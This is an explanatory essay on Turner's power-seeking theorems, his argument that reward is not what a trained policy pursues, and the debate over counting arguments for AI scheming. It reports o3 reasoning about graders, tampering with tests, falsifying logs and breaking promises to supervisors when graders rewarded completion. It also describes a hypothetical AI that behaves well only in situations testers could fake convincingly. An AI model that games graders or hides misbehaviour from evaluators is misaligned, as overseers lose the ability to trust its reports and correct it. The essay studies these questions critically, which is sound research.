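In the memo, Turner mainly attacked arguments based on counting the possible results of training and concluding that most are dangerous. In a footnote, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named both of his papers. This is harsher on the 2022 paper than his earlier verdict, and he didn't explain the difference. A joke in a footnote is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about the 2022 paper, but it shows that he no longer thought a more general theorem had solved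 the problem.

Turner wasn't arguing that AI is safe, and he said he had no positive argument that alignment is easy. He still worried, for reasons that don't rely on the theorems, that people would turn AI systems into agents and instruct them to complete large-scale projects, that competition would push companies to automate decisions, that states would misuse AI, and that power would become concentrated in opaque automated systems and their owners.

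In an October 2024 review of his own research, Turner wrote that he felt conflicted about the two papers. He was happy with and proud of his thesis and its 281 theorems, and he thought he had found elegant formal versions of meaningful concepts. But he also thought the papers embodied a loud confusion typical of LessWrong around 2018, because they treated reward as the agent's goal. He wrote that he sometimes fantasizes about retracting the 2021 paper, because it might lead readers to believe that optimal policies are useful in practice for predicting whether reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking.

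Turner's complaint is about how people use the paper. A retraction would suggest that the proofs were wrong. It would also involve the other four authors, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli, and Turner doesn't speak for them in his personal posts. A prominent warning on the first page would address his concern more directly.

Turner gives another reason for his change of outlook in the same review, in a passage about impact measures. Between 2018 and 2021, he expected a longer path to advanced AI, through robotics and agents trained in simulated games. Instead, AI systems learned language and general concepts, which he considered a much friendlier development.

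### Turner's later use of the 2022 theorem

Turner's *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, published by April 2026, uses the 2022 theorem to make a different point. It replies to Zack Davis, who had said in a group discussion that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans, not about AI psychology. Rob Bensinger had argued something similar in 2023. Suppose you pick a plan at random, with shorter plans more likely, from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as running a fast emulation of a human brain. Bensinger expected that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. If he is right, an AI's goals might seem not to matter.

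Turner answers that Bensinger makes a separate claim, that most *plans* that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Turner calls this *success-conditioned convergence*, as distinct from instrumental convergence, the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions. He argues that both claims depend on psychology, by which he means anything that affects how the AI computes its next action.

Suppose the plan most likely to succeed is dangerous and works 90% of the time, while the best safe plan works 80% of the time. The world determines this difference of ten percentage points, which Turner calls the *alignment tax*. Which plan an AI picks depends on whether it cares only about success or rejects dangerous plans, so you can't predict its choice from the list of plans alone. The danger would lie entirely in the task only if no safe plan could succeed.

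For instrumental convergence, he cites the 2022 paper as a demonstration. This is fair, because the theorem only covers procedures that respond to their parameters in the right way, which the stubborn Pac-Man procedure does not. In 2022 he and Tadepalli used the theorem to forecast what trained agents would do, but here he uses it to show what someone must establish about an AI's decision-making before drawing that conclusion.

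One commenter objected with an example from physics, in which an open sliding door connects two equal containers of gas. If you close the door, you will almost certainly not trap more than 55% of the particles on the left, because very few arrangements of the particles put that many there. In principle you could track the particles and move the door fast enough to sort them, but the number of arrangements is still a good first explanation of why you will fail. The commenter thought the number of dangerous plans might explain an AI disaster in the same way.

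Turner replied that it is still wrong to blame the space of plans *instead of* the way an AI picks from it, though he accepted that psychology matters more for some tasks than for others. The commenter has a point, since showing that an AI *could* favour safe plans doesn't show that it will. But there are good physical reasons to treat the arrangements of gas particles as about equally likely, and nobody has given comparable reasons for an AI's plans.

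Before this exchange, Turner had written in a forum comment that counting arguments aren't valid unless they account for which solutions neural networks tend to learn. But he still takes the possibility of dangerous planners seriously. In another comment, he considered an AI with misaligned goals that knows people test it with realistic fake situations. He reasoned that it would behave well in any situation it thought people could fake convincingly, and misbehave catastrophically only in situations they couldn't fake or wouldn't think to test.

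## The argument that reward is not what a trained policy pursues

Using the power-seeking theorems to predict how a trained agent will behave requires assuming that training an agent on a reward function gives it the goal of getting high reward. Turner disputed this assumption in July 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay that grew out of many conversations with alignment researcher Quintin Pope.

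### The argument in steps

Turner's example is an AI that a person trains by pressing a reward button whenever the AI puts trash in a trash can. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and would also reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Here a reward optimizer would seize the button and leave the trash on the floor. Turner argues that training probably won't produce one:

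1. Reward affects the network only by changing its weights, which makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.
2. While the AI puts trash away, its network is mostly processing information about trash, cans and its own movements. The updates strengthen those computations. They strengthen thoughts about reward only if such thoughts helped to produce the action.
3. Many things go along with reward in training. If the AI gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.
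4. High reward in training is therefore no special reason to expect a policy that values reward over one that values clean floors or red objects.
5. Once an AI cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button. Pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, and the AI would put away less trash in future.
6. So reward probably won't be a trained agent's main goal, and we can't read the agent's goals off its reward function.

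Step 1 describes the algorithm. Step 3 is the same point as the Pac-Man example, in which the network heads for corners instead of cherries. Step 2 is a guess about what happens inside a network, and Turner admitted he wasn't certain his model was right. He also pointed out that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly don't try to maximize it. This shows that selecting for something doesn't always produce agents that want it, but it doesn't show how often it does.

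Step 5 relies on instrumental convergence, as Turner says in the essay, because it assumes that agents with most goals have a reason to keep those goals. Pope added that the AI might want control of the button after all, to stop people from changing its values, and he counted this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. The essay's objection is therefore to treating the training reward as the agent's goal when applying the theorems, not to the thesis that the theorems were meant to support. If step 6 is right, what holds for most reward functions needn't hold for most of the goals that trained agents end up with.

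Turner also argues on conceptual grounds, independent of any forecast, that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as a goal. A utility function ranks outcomes, while a reward function produces a series of updates. Engineers often give extra reward for intermediate steps because it speeds up learning, not because they value those steps.

### A worked policy-gradient update

Turner later specified that the essay is about *model-free* policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the environment. The simplest one, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. The network gives each action a score called a *logit*, and an action's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. After the network samples an action, the method changes the logit of each action k by

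α × R × (1ₖ − πₖ),

where α is the learning rate, R is the reward, πₖ is the current probability of k, and 1ₖ is 1 if k was the sampled action and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a network chooses between two actions, A and B, each with probability 1/2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The network samples A and gets a reward of 1. A's logit rises by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, and B's falls by 0.05. The probability of A goes from 50% to about 52.5%. A reward of 2 would double each change to 0.1 and bring the probability to about 55%.

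Reward appears here only as a multiplier on the size of the step. The network doesn't take reward as an input, and it can produce actions afterwards without representing reward at all. A real network has no separate logit for each situation, so the method changes the weights that produce the logits, but reward still scales the step in the same way.

An action that the network never samples is never directly reinforced, however much reward it would bring. Suppose a third action seizes the reward button and yields a reward of 1,000, but the network initially gives it a probability of one in a billion. The network will almost certainly not sample this action in a million tries, so the trained policy may never take it, even though the optimal policy takes it immediately.

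Turner's original essay claimed that in policy gradient methods, reward reinforces whatever computations led to it. On 15 November 2022 he added a correction saying that this is not true in general, and that training instead uses reward to make some kinds of actions more likely in some kinds of situations. One reason the original claim fails is that practical methods usually scale each update by the *advantage*, how much better an action did than expected, rather than by the raw reward.

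If A always earns 1 and B always earns 0, the expected reward is 0.5, so A has an advantage of +0.5 and B of −0.5. Sampling A now raises its logit by 0.025 and lowers B's by the same amount. Sampling B has the same effect, because its advantage is negative. An action can therefore become more likely without being sampled, if another action earns less than expected. With raw reward, A's logit would rise by 0.05 half the time and otherwise not change, so the average update would be the same but noisier.

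Developers often train language models by comparing several answers to the same question, so the same reward can cause a large update, a small one or none. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes groups of five answers, in which a correct answer earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. If the advantage is the reward minus the group's average (many versions also rescale it), a correct answer has an advantage of 1.6 when the other four are wrong and 0.4 when only one is wrong. When all five are correct, the advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the calculation.

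That paper also has a good example of step 3. The reward depended only on the final answer, yet training moved the language model Qwen3-8B toward its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. To find out why, the researchers collected 20 answers to each of 256 questions, computed the advantages and took a single gradient step as a probe, separate from any actual training run. That step shifted the model's internal activations toward the thinking mode, a change that the reward function didn't specify.

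A commenter on Turner's 2024 memo thought that the use of advantages counted against Turner's argument. Advantages estimate how an action affects total future reward, so the commenter saw methods that use them as attempts to maximize that total more consistently than plain REINFORCE does, and thought better attempts would probably follow. This is right about the training method, but it doesn't settle what the trained network pursues, because the network doesn't take the advantage as an input either.

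### When training is guaranteed to find an optimal policy

Turner once defended optimal policies to Ngo by pointing to algorithms that provably converge to them. "Reward is not the optimization target" explains why he gave up this defence.

*Value iteration*, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly recalculates each entry from its neighbours. Suppose a corridor has five squares, and stepping onto the fifth brings a reward of 1 and ends the game. The discount rate is 0.9 and every estimate starts at 0. After one sweep, the fourth square has a value of 1. After two, the third has a value of 0.9, and after four, the first has a value of 0.729. An agent on the first square will now walk toward a reward it has never received. It would ignore a door beside the first square that offered 0.5 immediately, because 0.5 is less than 0.729.

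Value iteration needs a complete description of the environment. *Q-learning* also keeps a table but learns from experience. In a finite environment, it is guaranteed to converge to the optimal values if it keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. A learner that used the door a few times and then always repeated that choice would never find out about the fifth square.

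The guarantee doesn't apply to people, because nobody tries everything. If it did, to use Turner's example, their learning algorithm would eventually lead them to travel to the other side of the world for an extremely rewarding drug. It doesn't apply to an AI acting in the real world either, because an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

Large networks also lack the table that the classical guarantees assume. Correcting one entry of a table leaves the others unchanged, but a network uses the same weights for every input, so an update for one situation also changes what it does in others, including some that never came up in training. There are far more possible situations than training can cover. The weights can also converge to a mediocre solution or fail to converge at all. Training often produces high reward in practice, but the classical guarantees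 don't extend to what the network does in unfamiliar situations, which include shutdown if developers never let the agent practise resisting it.

### Whether researchers had made the mistake

Ngo had changed his own mind in a similar way some time earlier, but he thought Turner had overcorrected. He wrote that Turner had stated the claim "far too strongly" and that fewer people had made the mistake than Turner expected, including in mainstream reinforcement learning. Turner had said that any reasoning based on reward optimization was suspect until someone supported it in another way. Ngo answered that one should first check whether the people who reasoned this way had used the premise in the mistaken sense.

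Turner cited a paper titled "Reward Is Enough" as evidence that reinforcement learning researchers had assumed trained policies pursue reward. "Reward Is Enough" argues that maximizing reward is enough to produce general intelligence. Ngo replied that reward could be enough to drive training toward intelligence whether or not the trained policy pursues reward. Turner reread the paper, decided he had partly misunderstood it, and provisionally withdrew his comment.

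Ngo suggested distinguishing the training algorithm's target from the policy's target, and he disliked Turner's title because it implies that there is only one target. Biologists aren't confused when they describe evolution as optimizing for genetic fitness, even though humans don't aim at it. Ngo also thought that reward functions remain one of the few good tools developers have, since rewarding an agent for lying tends to make it less honest. Turner accepted this example but said he had little idea how to improve a reward function beyond avoiding obvious mistakes, because nobody knows which rewards produce which motivations.

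Another of Ngo's objections threatens the argument itself more. A sufficiently intelligent policy will know that it is in training and will think about reward, at least as a means to other ends. Ngo argued that if everyone agrees reward is likely to become a strong instrumental value, it is also plausible as a final goal, unless final goals form very differently from instrumental ones. This makes reward a better candidate for the main goal than the many other things that happen to accompany it in step 3, though it doesn't show that reward will be the main goal.

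Two researchers who co-wrote an influential 2019 paper on learned optimization also replied that it already contained the main idea. Turner objected that the paper still called reward an "objective". He later reread a related essay and conceded that at least some people had understood the point before him.

Some people had not, including Turner during his doctorate. In a later note on the essay, he reported that Bengio had claimed on a slide at an alignment workshop that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers, and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. Another reader suspected that Bengio meant only that training searches for policies with high reward. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio was describing the trained policies, though he found Bengio's later clarifications inconsistent with the slides. We have only Turner's account of this conversation.

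### Optimized for reward and optimal for reward

In 2024, a commenter who had taught reinforcement learning gave a different explanation of the error. He wrote that people had known the update equation for years, and that students who implement these algorithms immediately see that reward weights the updates. He thought people had instead confused "this policy is optimized for X" with "this policy is optimal for X". In the example with the rare third action, a million updates have optimized the network for reward, but the network is far from optimal because it never seizes the button.

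The commenter thought the confusion was understandable. Optimal agents are easier to analyse, and some researchers expected them to resemble powerful future systems. The most impressive systems of the mid-2010s, such as AlphaGo, also contained a component that searched for actions with high predicted value. He also warned against the opposite error. Someone who thinks of training as "just" making certain actions more likely may conclude that it can never produce a system that plans toward goals, but that doesn't follow.

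Better training won't necessarily make the theorems more accurate, because it can make a policy steadily better at its tasks without making it any more likely to find the highest-scoring action.

### Agents that plan with predicted reward

Critics also doubted that Turner's argument covers all the relevant algorithms. *Model-based* methods learn to predict what will happen and use those predictions to choose or improve actions. For example, DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment, including expected rewards, and trains its policy on sequences of events generated by that model. One commenter saw it as a step toward real utility maximization and noted that its developers claimed record results on many problems. The commenter thought Bostrom had such methods in mind when he wrote in *Superintelligence* that a reinforcement learning agent's final goal is to maximize future reward, and that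 an argument about REINFORCE therefore doesn't refute him.

However, a planning agent usually doesn't consult the actual reward function. As another commenter explained, the game-playing program AlphaZero evaluates most imagined positions with a *learned value function*, a network that estimates how good they are. An agent deciding whether to invent a new kind of microscope would also need a learned estimate, because no external reward function could score such a vague idea. The learned estimate may come very close to the true value in a simple, well-explored environment, but it may not in the real world. If it doesn't, the agent plans toward whatever its estimate rates highly.

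Model-based agents fit the theorems better than model-free ones because they contain a function that scores outcomes and a process that uses the scores. But that function is still learned, so a theorem about most reward functions applies to such an agent only if its learned function resembles a typical member of the set the theorem covers.

Restricting the argument to model-free training may not protect it either, because such training can in principle produce a network that has learned to plan and to learn from reward internally, as one critic argued. The type of training algorithm therefore doesn't determine what kind of agent it produces. Model-based training could also produce an agent that doesn't pursue reward.

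### Language models that already know about reward

In 2022 Turner asked why an AI early in its training would think "if I put trash away, I will get reward" any more than "if I put trash away, the wall will be blue". By 2025 he no longer endorsed this argument. A language model has read about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about reward from the start, and by the logic of step 2 training can reinforce those thoughts. Turner had written in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case.

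In December 2025, he wrote a follow-up to the essay after readers asked whether widespread reward hacking had proved him wrong. He answered that people use "reward hacking" for two things. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output, for example by hardcoding the answers to a set of tests. In *reward optimization*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. He thought the reward hacking seen so far was almost entirely specification gaming. He also cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a model toward editing its own reward function, which the model did in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

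Turner now considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that it wouldn't arise spontaneously from ordinary training. His conditions for being proved wrong include a model choosing reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks. The model must also try to influence the reward signal itself, and it must not have been trained specifically to maximize reward.

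Some readers thought this was the wrong test. One wrote that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with tests, which is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. Such a model could be unsafe for similar reasons even if it never overwrote its reward. Olli Järviniemi had praised Turner's essay in a review, which he retracted and then reinstated with a clarification. He still thought it was not true by definition that trained models pursue reward, but he considered various forms of reward-seeking very likely.

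### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published evidence from the training of o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. They define *metagaming* as reasoning about how someone grades or oversees a task when the task itself doesn't supply that information. They studied successive versions of the model from a period of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training.

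On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on tests of this kind. On capability tests this share stayed at zero, but metagaming, a broader category, rose on both kinds of test. The model speculated about hidden tests, looked for grading scripts and in one case wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

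In another scenario, incentives affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. The model learned before a test that a high score would block its deployment, and this reasoning increased a lot over the course of training. When the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment, there was no such increase.

Safety training had mixed effects. The following figures compare the last version from the capabilities run with the o3 that OpenAI deployed.

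| Scenario | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| A high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In a third scenario, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large drop in the first row could mean that the model had learned better motives or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. OpenAI was still working on how to tell these two explanations apart. In ordinary use, metagaming appeared in about 0.03% of the assistant turns that OpenAI sampled from ChatGPT.

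These results count against step 2 as Turner first applied it, because training on capabilities made thoughts about grading more common. He had not expected this in 2022 but allowed for it by 2025. The results don't show that reward was the model's goal, however. As Turner pointed out in his follow-up, a model that writes about getting a high reward might be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake. Over this part of training, the rate of misaligned actions in one closely studied scenario fluctuated but showed no significant net change.

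### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), a study from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped those preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so neither copy could simply imitate behaviour it had read about.

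The grader and the users need to want opposite things because a model may infer what one authority wants from what another wants. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. If the grader and the users disagree, a model that follows the grader can't be doing so to please the users.

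To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's lean toward the grader. That explanation is plausible, but it means the method isn't equally reliable everywhere.

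They then tested four versions of o3 from the capabilities run, with 36 separately trained copies of each. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader against users, leadership or the law grew during training. Their choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main task sets, and the results were mixed on the other two.

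The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it read any documents, so most of the difference comes from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second scenario, about falsified reports, gave similar results.

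This experiment resembles the swaps in the 2022 theorem about retargetable decision-makers, with the grader's preference as the parameter. When the preferences were swapped, the late version went from usually breaking its promise to usually keeping it, while the early version usually kept it either way. Training had made the model easier to redirect, and Turner and Tadepalli had speculated that better algorithms would be easier to redirect. But the experiment has only two options, one on each side, so the theorem doesn't imply that most parameter settings favor either one.

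Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner defines reward optimization. They include models that please the grader to achieve some other goal, and in the promise scenario the model that follows the grader also completes its task. A few transcripts come closer to Turner's definition. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but the model saw that a grader rewarded even ones and ignored the user. These transcripts still don't meet Turner's test, because the researchers picked them by hand and the model was following a grader rather than tampering with it.

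The main comparisons in both studies use versions of o3 without safety training. Højmark and colleagues also summarize Anthropic's findings on newer models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. If that representation helps the model earn reward, training would tend to strengthen it. Turner considered this path to reward-seeking unlikely in 2022.

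### How learned reward hacking generalizes

A model can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without learning to satisfy graders in general. To test whether learning to hack has broader effects, Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that others had trained to hack. They measured how far each model's choice between two coding styles shifted toward the grader's preference, which was unrelated to the hacks. Learning to hack made both models more sensitive to that preference. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

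Turner's mechanism accounts for this quite well. When a hack earns reward, attention to the grader often helped produce the hack, so the update strengthens both. Honest work relies less on attention to the grader, so rewarding it strengthens that attention less. The goals a model develops would then depend on which strategies it used to earn reward, and two models trained on the same reward function could end up with different goals.

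In earlier experiments that Højmark and colleagues cite, training on open reward hacking also increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on o3's capabilities run and found no misaligned behaviour. But successful reward hacking was very rare in that run, so the results are compatible. More reasoning about graders doesn't seem to be enough to cause the broader misalignment.

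One partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that hacking no longer means defying them. Training the model on invented documents to change its beliefs appears to work less well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that such training does not inoculate a model against misalignment from reward hacking. If such beliefs can be shallow, Højmark and colleagues' method may also miss some reward-seeking, because a model that barely absorbed the documents would show little change whatever its goals. The researchers found that models often failed to recall the documents in some environments. This makes small shifts such as Kimi's hard to interpret, but it is no reason to doubt the large ones.

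## Whether counting goals predicts what training finds

Suppose that training does leave a network with something like a goal. The theorems imply that most goals in an orbit favour keeping options open. Inferring that the network's goal probably does too requires assuming that training is about equally likely to produce each goal in the orbit. Turner rejected this kind of reasoning in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, the March 2024 memo in which he dismissed his own two papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

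The memo is mainly about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training only because this will help it pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument for scheming in a report. A model that gets high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training serves nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" schemers that get high reward, so other things equal, training should find one.

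### The overfitting parallel

Turner took his reply from a draft of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). The essay uses an argument of the same form to reach the plainly false conclusion that training should find a network that overfits. A network that generalizes has to give specific answers to problems it has never seen, while one that overfits gets the training problems right and can answer the others in any way. So there are "more" networks that overfit.

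Their example is four-digit addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999 and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions that assign a sum to every pair. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 of these functions give the right answers to a training set of 992 problems.

Nearly all of these functions are useless on new problems. A function drawn at random gets each new sum right with probability 1/19,999, so it gets about 5,000 out of 100 million right. The share of functions that get at least half of the n new sums right is so small that Belrose and Pope's software rounded it to zero when they tried to compute it. There are fewer than 2^n ways to choose which answers are correct, and each has a probability of at most (1/19,999)^(n/2), so the share is below one in 10^184,000,000.

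Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Caballero and colleagues in which networks trained on this problem generalize. If training drew one of these functions at random, no network would learn to add from 992 examples. Wider networks also usually generalize better, whereas the count predicts that larger networks will do worse because they can represent more bad functions.

Neural networks can represent functions that fit their training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whom Belrose and Pope also cite, showed this by rewarding networks for failing on held-out data. The networks reached near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy, even though there were bad solutions close to the ones it found.

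Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how you divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The power-seeking theorems have a similar problem. In the earlier lamp example, the share of goals that favoured leaving the lamp plugged in depended on what counted as an outcome.

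### Functions and parameter volume

Training doesn't select a function directly. It adjusts the network's *parameters*, mainly its weights, and many settings of the parameters compute the same function.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, each either 0 or 1. Its input x is also 0 or 1, and its output is a × b × x. If both weights are 1, the network copies x, and with any of the other three weight settings it always outputs 0. If the training data only show that an input of 0 should give 0, both functions fit. "Always 0" is 1/2 of the total if we count functions, but 3/4 if we count settings.

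The weights of a real network usually vary continuously, so researchers talk about the *volume* of parameter space that implements a function. More precisely, let P(f) be the probability that randomly chosen parameters implement the function f, and let P(S) be the total probability of all functions that fit the training set S. If we kept drawing random parameters until the network fitted S, we would get a function f that fits S with probability

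P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S).

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared this probability with how often training finds each function. They trained networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of repeatedly adjusting weights to reduce errors on small batches of data, and with several variants. They treated each possible labelling of the test examples as a separate function and counted how often each one came up, typically training between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment. They estimated the probability under random sampling with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

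The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several architectures and datasets, including handwritten digits and film reviews. The probabilities under random sampling varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude and were much higher for simple functions with few errors. Changing the optimizer or the batch size made a smaller difference. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), had found similar agreement on a simpler task and some signs that SGD sometimes departs from random sampling.

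Later experiments conflicted, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tried to reconcile them. Peleg and Hein guessed weights at random until a network classified up to 32 training examples correctly. These networks generalized worse than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used much more data and found that, in many models, most of the weight settings with low training error, measured by volume, generalized about as well as SGD's solutions or better.

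Pakman and colleagues studied networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights. For training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, they estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

So parameter volume predicts what training finds much better than the number of functions does, but the training method also matters, especially when data are scarce. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that gradient descent has additional biases that favour generalization. Mingard's and Pakman's groups ran their experiments on classification tasks, and neither group used reinforcement learning or measured the volume of parameters that corresponds to different goals.

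### Hubinger's reply and Turner's answer

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had used a counting argument in a talk on deceptive AI, objected in the comments on the essay that Belrose and Pope had rebutted a cruder argument than his. He agreed that counting functions is invalid but said his own arguments had always been about parameterizations, the different ways of implementing a function.

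His example was a set of data points on a line. There are a great many ways to memorize the points, since a memorizer can do anything elsewhere. There are also many programs that compute the line, because you can take the shortest one and add code that does nothing.

Suppose every program is a string of 100 bits, and describing the line takes 10 bits. The other 90 bits can be anything, so 2⁹⁰ strings compute the line. If listing the training points takes 60 bits, only 2⁴⁰ strings memorize them. If each of those strings behaves differently on new inputs, the memorizers compute 2⁴⁰ functions and the line is only one, but the line still has 2⁵⁰ times as many programs. Counting programs therefore predicts generalization, so the overfitting parallel doesn't refute that kind of counting.

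In the talk, Hubinger had said that there is essentially only one model with exactly the right values built in, and that there are more models that learn to defer to those values. Turner was not persuaded that Hubinger had been counting parameterizations, and pointed out that a great many parameterizations also have the right values built in. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level.

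Turner also noted that Hubinger thought nobody understood the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do such a count. In an edit to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* dated 5 March 2024, Turner considered whether Hubinger's argument was really about the *Solomonoff prior*, an idealized rule that gives shorter programs more weight. He thought an argument from that prior would be even weaker than counting functions, which at least has something to do with neural networks. He invited proponents to present better arguments and said he considered the case closed until they did.

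Hubinger denied that his criticism depended on the Solomonoff prior, and said he would happily replace it with whatever came closest to deep learning. One of the essay's authors suggested the kind of approximation that Mingard and colleagues had used. Hubinger liked the idea but warned that it is hard to draw conclusions about something like deception from low-level properties of a network. Neither side produced an estimate. Turner is right that an argument nobody has carried out shouldn't make anyone confident that AI systems will scheme. But the lack of a completed argument isn't evidence that they won't, so Belrose and Pope needed other grounds for putting the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The essay relies on brief remarks about inductive bias, for example that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change.

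Another participant asked whether instrumental convergence was unsound for the same reason. Hubinger replied that there is a valid counting argument for it, but that the argument has to count algorithms instead of functions. Turner's theorems don't count either of these.

### Later defences

Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason why training wouldn't select it. Belrose and Pope replied that one could once have said the same about overfitting. That is a fair objection to using the hazy argument as a forecast, but the argument is still a reason to investigate scheming, since researchers also had to find out by experiment that large networks generalize.

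Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a more detailed defence in a later comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He argued that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, because a short description leaves more bits free to vary. In his view, a schemer's description can be short if it leaves the goal to chance, since a capable enough planner will give the right answers in training whatever its goal is.

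In the 100-bit example, suppose a schemer needs 40 bits of planning machinery and takes its goal from whatever bits come next, while a system that wants the right thing needs 50 bits. Then schemers outnumber well-meaning systems 2⁶⁰ to 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand to one. If the schemer's machinery takes 60 bits, the ratio is reversed. Byrnes showed that one can expect networks to generalize and still worry about scheming, but not which description is shorter in a real network. He also conceded that deception takes extra computation, which counts against it to some degree, and that his argument carries almost no weight for systems that can't yet scheme.

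A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* applied the counting argument directly to weights. Of all the possible weight settings that would make an enormous network superintelligent, the commenter expected only a vanishingly small share to make it friendly to humans. The post's author replied that most DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse probably wouldn't give it legs, yet evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs.

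The commenter is right to count settings, but counts every setting that makes the model intelligent enough, while researchers in the experiments on volume counted only those that fit the training data. The commenter's count therefore leaves out any effect the data have in favouring friendly behaviour. The commenter agreed that almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes the odds. The post's author thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train AI systems.

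### How far the objection reaches the theorems

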